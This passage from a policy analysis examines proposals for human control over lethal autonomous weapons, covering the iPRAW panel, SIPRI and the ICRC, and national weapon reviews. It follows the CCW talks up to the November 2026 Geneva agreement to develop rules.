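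Amoroso and Tamburrini reached a similar conclusion by comparing two extremes. The Dutch government had advocated a "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan the operation. This might work against a known bunker, but it helps little when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity, especially among civilians. Requiring strict human control of every attack would be too restrictive, since it could outlaw defences such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome.

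Unlike the panel, they propose a default rule that a person must choose every target, either unaided or from a list of options, unless states have agreed on an exception. For a target that people selected during planning, the machine could propose the strike and a person would confirm that nothing relevant had changed. The same could apply on the high seas or in a desert, once a person has confirmed that no civilians are present. Supervision with a veto could be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles. They treat loitering, swarming and learned decision-making as reasons for stricter control, and they never accept full autonomy. With a default, a government that wants less control has to justify it, whereas under the panel's approach it could just say that its context is special.

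SIPRI and the ICRC start from the risks of an attack and combine three kinds of measure:

- **Limits on the weapon**, such as its types of target, area, running time and munitions, with a mechanism that stops it outside those limits.
- **Control of the environment**, for example by declaring an exclusion zone at sea or putting up barriers and warnings on land.
- **Human supervision**, with the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off.

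The measures can partly compensate for one another. A weapon that attacks only warships in a closed sea area needs less supervision than one that attacks bridges, because a warship is military by nature, while a bridge may stop being a military objective during the operation. In the valley, the commander cannot put up barriers on enemy ground and so has to rely mostly on supervision. SIPRI and the ICRC think supervision is necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments.

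### What could anyone measure?

Applied to the weapon in the valley, the approaches differ in what they demand and in how far an inspector could check it.

| | What the valley weapon would need | What an inspector could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPRAW | An operator who understands the scene and can stop the strike | Whether the display and the abort command work | How much understanding is sufficient |
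| SIPRI and the ICRC | Limits on targets, area and time, with live supervision | The programmed limits and the crew's ability to switch the weapon off | The longest permissible time and largest area |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A person who chooses each target | Whether the weapon can fire without that choice | How long the person needs to deliberate |

Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is the easiest to test, because a weapon either can or cannot fire before a person chooses the target. The test would not detect an operator who always picks the first target on the list. The limits that SIPRI and the ICRC describe are measurable in minutes and square metres, but according to their study, the permissible values depend on the weapon, the place and other factors.

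It does cite one numerical rule, for the number of people needed to operate robots safely. The researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke proposed

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

where Nh is the number of people, Nv the number of vehicles and Np the number of payloads on them. The extra person is a safety officer. For the 20 drones in the previous section, with one payload each, the formula gives 20 + 20 + 1 = 41 people, compared with the single operator in that example. Few armed forces would buy swarms on those terms. The formula also fixes only the size of the crew, so 41 badly trained people would satisfy it.

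A standard that depends on context can still contain numbers. Suppose, as another illustration, that civilians arrive in an area at random, at an average rate of λ groups per hour. The chance that at least one group arrives within t hours is

1 − e^(−λt)

On a remote hillside with one arrival every ten hours, the chance of an arrival during a 40-minute operation is about 6%. On a village road with six arrivals an hour, it is 98%. If states accepted a 5% risk of an arrival after the last human decision, that single rule would let the weapon operate for about 31 minutes on the hillside but 31 seconds on the road.

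The calculation has weaknesses. Refugees arrive together, often because of the fighting, and a commander may not know the usual rate. A strike also does not automatically become unlawful when civilians arrive. Above all, somebody has to choose the 5%. The panel and the other two proposals give no such figure, and they set no maximum error rate for recognising targets.

Worked cases could narrow the gap without setting a single number for every weapon. UNIDIR (2026) has published a compendium of scenarios involving LAWS, similar to the exercise the panel recommended seven years earlier. However, the panel addressed its request to governments because only they can commit their armed forces to an answer. In the valley case, a government would have to state whether its commander may activate the weapon at 10:00, who must be watching at 10:25, and whether the weapon may fire at 10:40 if the video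 link has failed.

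## How did the panel want human control written into rules, and what have states done?

A compendium of cases can help states write rules, but it does not bind them. iPRAW wanted the CCW's members to regulate autonomous weapons, and sent them recommendations in 2018, 2020 and 2021. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules on these weapons, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

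### What the panel recommended

iPRAW's *Concluding Report* of 2018 closed only the first phase of the panel's work. In 2020 iPRAW condensed its advice into the four pages of *A Path towards the Regulation of LAWS*. *Building Blocks*, which iPRAW published in July 2021, outlines a regulation in three parts: the challenges it should address, the human element at its core, and the elements of the legal and practical framework itself. The panel had told the GGE in 2019 that human control had to be the foundation of any policy.

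These papers were not binding. If states turned the panel's model into obligations, they would have to design weapons so that operators can understand the situation and intervene, and train and instruct their forces to do both. They would also have to work out what this requires for each weapon and setting, since the panel rejected a single standard.

The panel left the legal form open. In its 2021 study of national rules, iPRAW counted both new legal instruments and the application of existing law as regulation, which could range from a ban to soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. A member state that let a weapon counterattack without human judgement would break international law under a new CCW protocol, but only a political commitment under a declaration. Leaving the form open probably helped a panel with American, Russian and Chinese members reach consensus, but it also meant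 the panel said little about a question that divided governments. The 2021 post on the ICRC's blog lists disagreement over the form of regulation as one of three obstacles in the GGE.

In its 2019 statement, iPRAW called inaction "not a viable option" because the ethical, legal and political implications were too wide-ranging to leave unaddressed. It also held that national weapon reviews were not enough. In these reviews, which Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires, a state checks a new weapon against the law before using it.

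The statement did not explain where reviews fall short, but one limit is that reviewers apply the law that already binds their state. If that law has no clear rule on human control, they cannot reject a weapon simply because it lacks human control. A defender of reviews could reply that such a weapon would fail the existing tests of distinction and proportionality anyway. Russia takes roughly this view and argues that faithful implementation of existing law can address the concerns about LAWS. For that to work, states would have to review weapons rigorously and in comparable ways.

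### National rules in 2021

The panel's August 2021 study tested this assumption, although it covered only five cases. Panel members searched public documents in the countries' own languages. They found that few rules dealt directly with LAWS and that reviews differed widely.

| | Weapon reviews | Rules touching autonomy or software |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | It has rules for testing military equipment, but the public ones do not mention Article 36 reviews. | Its 2020 export law covers technical information and data. The final text omits a proposed mention of source code and algorithms. |
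| **Japan** | It says it reviews weapons under IHL, and it proposed adding reviews to the CCW's annual report. | Its AI strategy deals only with civilian uses. |
| **Russia** | It regards reviews as a duty under customary law and assesses prototypes for distinction and excessive damage. | A 2020 policy paper favours AI exports, with restrictions only where they directly affect national security. |
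| **United States** | It has not ratified the protocol, but its own directives require legal reviews before development and again before deployment. | A Pentagon directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". |
| **Germany and the EU** | Germany formalised its review procedure in 2015 and 2016. | The European Defence Fund excludes products that do not ensure human control over their critical functions. |

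The American directive comes closest to what the panel wanted, because it sets a design requirement and also obliges commanders and operators to use such weapons with appropriate care, but it lets the Pentagon decide what "appropriate" means.

German and American reviewers consider only a weapon's usual and intended uses. This is a particular problem for autonomous weapons, because the control they need depends heavily on where they operate. For example, a navy might buy a weapon to attack warships on the open sea, and reviewers might approve it for that use. If a commander later sends it into a strait full of ferries, the hardware and software will be the same, but the reviewers will not have considered whether an operator could tell a ferry from a landing ship in time.

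Testing was also inadequate. The panel cited a study for the US Congress that found methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring its performance and safety, especially in safety-critical systems. iPRAW therefore wanted states to examine whether their criteria suited software, including the data used to train it.

Export controls had a similar weakness. Governments traditionally control hardware, and the panel concluded that this approach could not contain easily modified software. For example, a company might export a surveillance drone with a licence and later send its customer a software file that enables the drone to recognise vehicles and steer into them. German controls covered drones, sensors and some software, but the panel could not establish how far they covered training data. iPRAW had already linked export controls to human control in a 2020 paper, as an option outside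 the CCW, but in 2021 it was still asking for independent studies of whether such controls could work.

Much of the panel's advice was for states to exchange good practices on reviews, testing and training. This would help governments that want to improve their procedures, but it would not constrain the others. The study contains a stronger argument for international rules, which is that they would leave fewer decisions to national discretion and so be less exposed to policy changes. For example, the Obama administration tightened US rules on drone exports and brought almost 50 other states into a joint declaration, but the Trump administration loosened the export rules by reinterpreting an international missile-technology regime.

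### A definition that contains the standard

Any regulation also has to make clear which weapons it covers. In its 2021 study, the panel described LAWS as weapons with autonomy in their critical functions, by which it meant weapons without *sufficient* human control over selecting and engaging targets. These two descriptions do not cover the same weapons. The interceptor from the panel's 2019 example is a LAWS under the first, because it selects and engages shells by itself, but not under the second, because the panel considered supervision sufficient control.

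Under the second description, banning LAWS would mean banning weapons without sufficient human control, which is the same as requiring sufficient human control. States would then dispute what counts as "sufficient", since a government can always argue that its own control is enough. They could not use the definition to decide a case until they said how much control is enough. The same weapon could also change category between missions, depending on who was watching it and where.

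In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) argues against continuing to look for a better category. Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, belonged to both iPRAW and ICRAC. Arms control has often worked by defining a type of weapon and then counting it, as the treaty on conventional forces in Europe did with military hardware. This method fails for autonomous weapons because almost any weapon could be given autonomous functions, and nobody can tell from the outside how much it depends on human input. Sauer therefore considers the attempt to define LAWS "misconceived from the very beginning". He adds that some participants in the CCW complained about the missing definition to justify delay.

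A regulation can still define its scope simply, as long as the definition does not also have to set the standard. Brazil suggested this in two working papers for the GGE in August 2020, which FUNAG reprinted. Brazil warned against a "conceptual trap" and asked the group to adopt the definition used by SIPRI and the ICRC, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. Separate rules would set how much control such weapons need. The interceptor would fall within the scope, but Brazil would allow it more freedom than an offensive weapon because a missile attack leaves so little time to respond.

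This is a better basis for a rule than the panel's definition, because a government could not escape the rule by declaring its control sufficient. Brazil then complicated its proposal with a longer definition that requires a weapon to recognise patterns and learn from experience. A simple weapon that homes in on any radar signal might not meet this definition. The post on the ICRC's blog lists such a focus on specific technologies as another obstacle in the GGE.

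### The guiding principles of 2019

In November 2019 the CCW states adopted eleven guiding principles. Under principle (b), humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under principle (c), "human-machine interaction" should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. This interaction can take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life, and its quality and extent depend on factors such as the operational context. Principle (d) requires a responsible chain of human command and control.

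Like the panel's model, principle (c) covers both design and use and makes the human role depend on context. But it does not state what the person must know or be able to do. Suppose that, in the valley example from the previous section, nobody watches the weapon during the 40 minutes between activation and strike. The commander is responsible for the decision, belongs to a chain of command and has interacted with the weapon by switching it on. A government that considers the attack lawful could argue that this meets all three principles. The panel's model would require an operator who could see the families and stop the strike.

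Governments disagreed about how much they had achieved. Germany called the 2019 outcome "an important milestone" and described the principles as politically binding. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that diplomacy was moving very slowly. Around thirty countries wanted negotiations on a binding treaty straight away.

The states also gave the GGE a more demanding task. According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the group at first only had to explore and agree on possible recommendations. From 2019 it had to work on "aspects of the normative and operational framework" for LAWS, in time for the CCW's 2021 review conference. The pandemic disrupted its 2020 meetings.

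### Sauer's case that regulation was feasible

Sauer wrote during this delay and did not expect a quick success. Blinding lasers were an exotic weapon that states could give up without losing much, but autonomy could bring advantages across whole armed forces. One person could direct dozens of machines, and weapons could keep working when the enemy jams their communications. Above all, they could react faster than an opponent who waits for a human command.

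He argued that the same speed gives the great powers a reason to accept limits. When machines on both sides react to each other faster than people can think, there may be nobody in a position to stop an unwanted escalation. To move towards regulation, Sauer proposed three steps:

1. States agree on common language, including a positive obligation to keep weapons under human control.
2. They share case studies of particular weapons and missions, to learn what control involves in practice.
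3. They develop a scheme with minimum standards for design, such as the layout of interfaces, and with levels of supervision that vary with the weapon, the target, the environment and the length of the mission.

Sauer illustrates the third step with two weapons. A frigate's defence system could fire at incoming missiles on its own for short periods on an uncluttered sea. A well-informed person would have to trigger every shot from an AI-assisted tank gun in a city.

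The proposal makes a good case that states could write such rules, but a weaker one that the leading military powers would agree to them. Sauer hoped for public pressure and cited surveys by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in which global opposition to LAWS rose from 56% in 2016 to 61% in 2018. Opposition was 52% in the United States, 59% in China and 60% in Russia. The surveys came from an organisation that campaigns against these weapons, and people who oppose them in a poll will not necessarily press their government about it, especially where protest is risky. Sauer himself thought the CCW would probably produce only soft law and might break down completely.

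### From deadlock to a two-year deadline

In 2021, the GGE could not agree on a report for the review conference, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The chair instead published a personal summary of the discussions, with possible elements for later recommendations. *Building Blocks* had been available to the delegations since July.

Many governments moved closer to agreement on what the rules should say. *Laws for LAWS*, an analysis from the New York office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes broad support for rules with two parts. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that do not allow for human control and accept positive obligations to control the rest. The foundation urged willing states to pursue such rules in 2023, if necessary through the UN General Assembly or a separate process, where no single state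 could block them.

The two parts roughly correspond to control by design and control in use. A prohibition on weapons that do not *allow* for control is also easier to apply than the panel's definition of LAWS. An inspector can check whether a weapon has a working abort command, but cannot tell from the hardware whether an operator will have sufficient control on a future mission. The second part still needs a standard for sufficient control.

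The GGE chair's draft of May 2025, known as the "rolling text", used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines two terms that states had disagreed over in 2020, when a US State Department lawyer opposed "human control" as a standard and Brazil rejected "human judgment" as too subjective. Like Brazil's first definition, the draft identified LAWS by what they do without human intervention and dealt with control separately. As in the panel's work, control depends on context. But "context-appropriate" is as open to dispute as "sufficient", and the panel's two abilities, understanding the situation and being able to intervene, give a government more to check.

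The states took their next decision on 21 November 2026, at a UN arms conference in Geneva. They agreed to start developing international rules after 13 years of discussion, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the Reuters report *'Killer robots'* (The News International, 2026).

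The talks lasted into the early hours of Saturday and ended in a compromise. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes rules that "could be legally binding, but could also be optional". Negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

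The reported compromise goes further than Sauer's pessimistic scenario of a breakdown, but it does not yet disprove his forecast of soft law. Its deadline applies only to the drafting, so opponents of a treaty could still accept a text in 2028 on the condition that it stays voluntary.

### How much of this came from the panel?

iPRAW promoted human control in Geneva from 2018, and by 2026 the idea was at the centre of the debate. This does not show that the panel put it there. Sauer credits Article 36 with introducing the call for "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's directive on human judgement dates from 2012, five years before iPRAW existed. In *Building Blocks* the borrowing visibly went the other way, because the panel organised its advice around the "normative and operational framework" that states had written into the GGE's mandate.

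The clearest documented response came from ICRAC, which welcomed the distinction between control by design and control in use but does not speak for any government. Sauer also used the distinction, but as a member of the panel.

The evidence that the panel influenced governments is weaker. Brazil invited Anja Dahlmann to present the panel's work in Rio in February 2020. Its working papers six months later made human control the cornerstone of a regulation and treated defence against missiles differently from attack, much as the panel had distinguished an interceptor from a counterattack. The presentation may have influenced Brazil, but its papers cite the study by SIPRI and the ICRC and do not mention iPRAW. The European Defence Fund's rule also fits the panel's position, but the panel's own study connects the rule with resolutions of the European Parliament and does not attribute it to the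 panel.

The panel had access to policy discussions in Germany. Dahlmann and Sauer joined an expert commission on the responsible use of technology in the Future Combat Air System, a European defence project that includes Germany and France. The German Foreign Office, which funded iPRAW, also held an online forum for the GGE in April 2020, with 320 participants representing 63 CCW states. According to Sauer, the forum reinforced the importance of further work on the human element.

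The panel's access did not bring quick results. In March 2019, eleven months after presenting the panel's model in Geneva, Dahlmann and Dickow were still urging the German government to explain what it understood by "human control". They suggested that the Defence Ministry do this in a strategy document, and hoped the EU would adopt a common position with proposals for what control should look like. The Foreign Office could pay for the panel's advice and promote it abroad, but the Defence Ministry would have had to apply it to German weapons.
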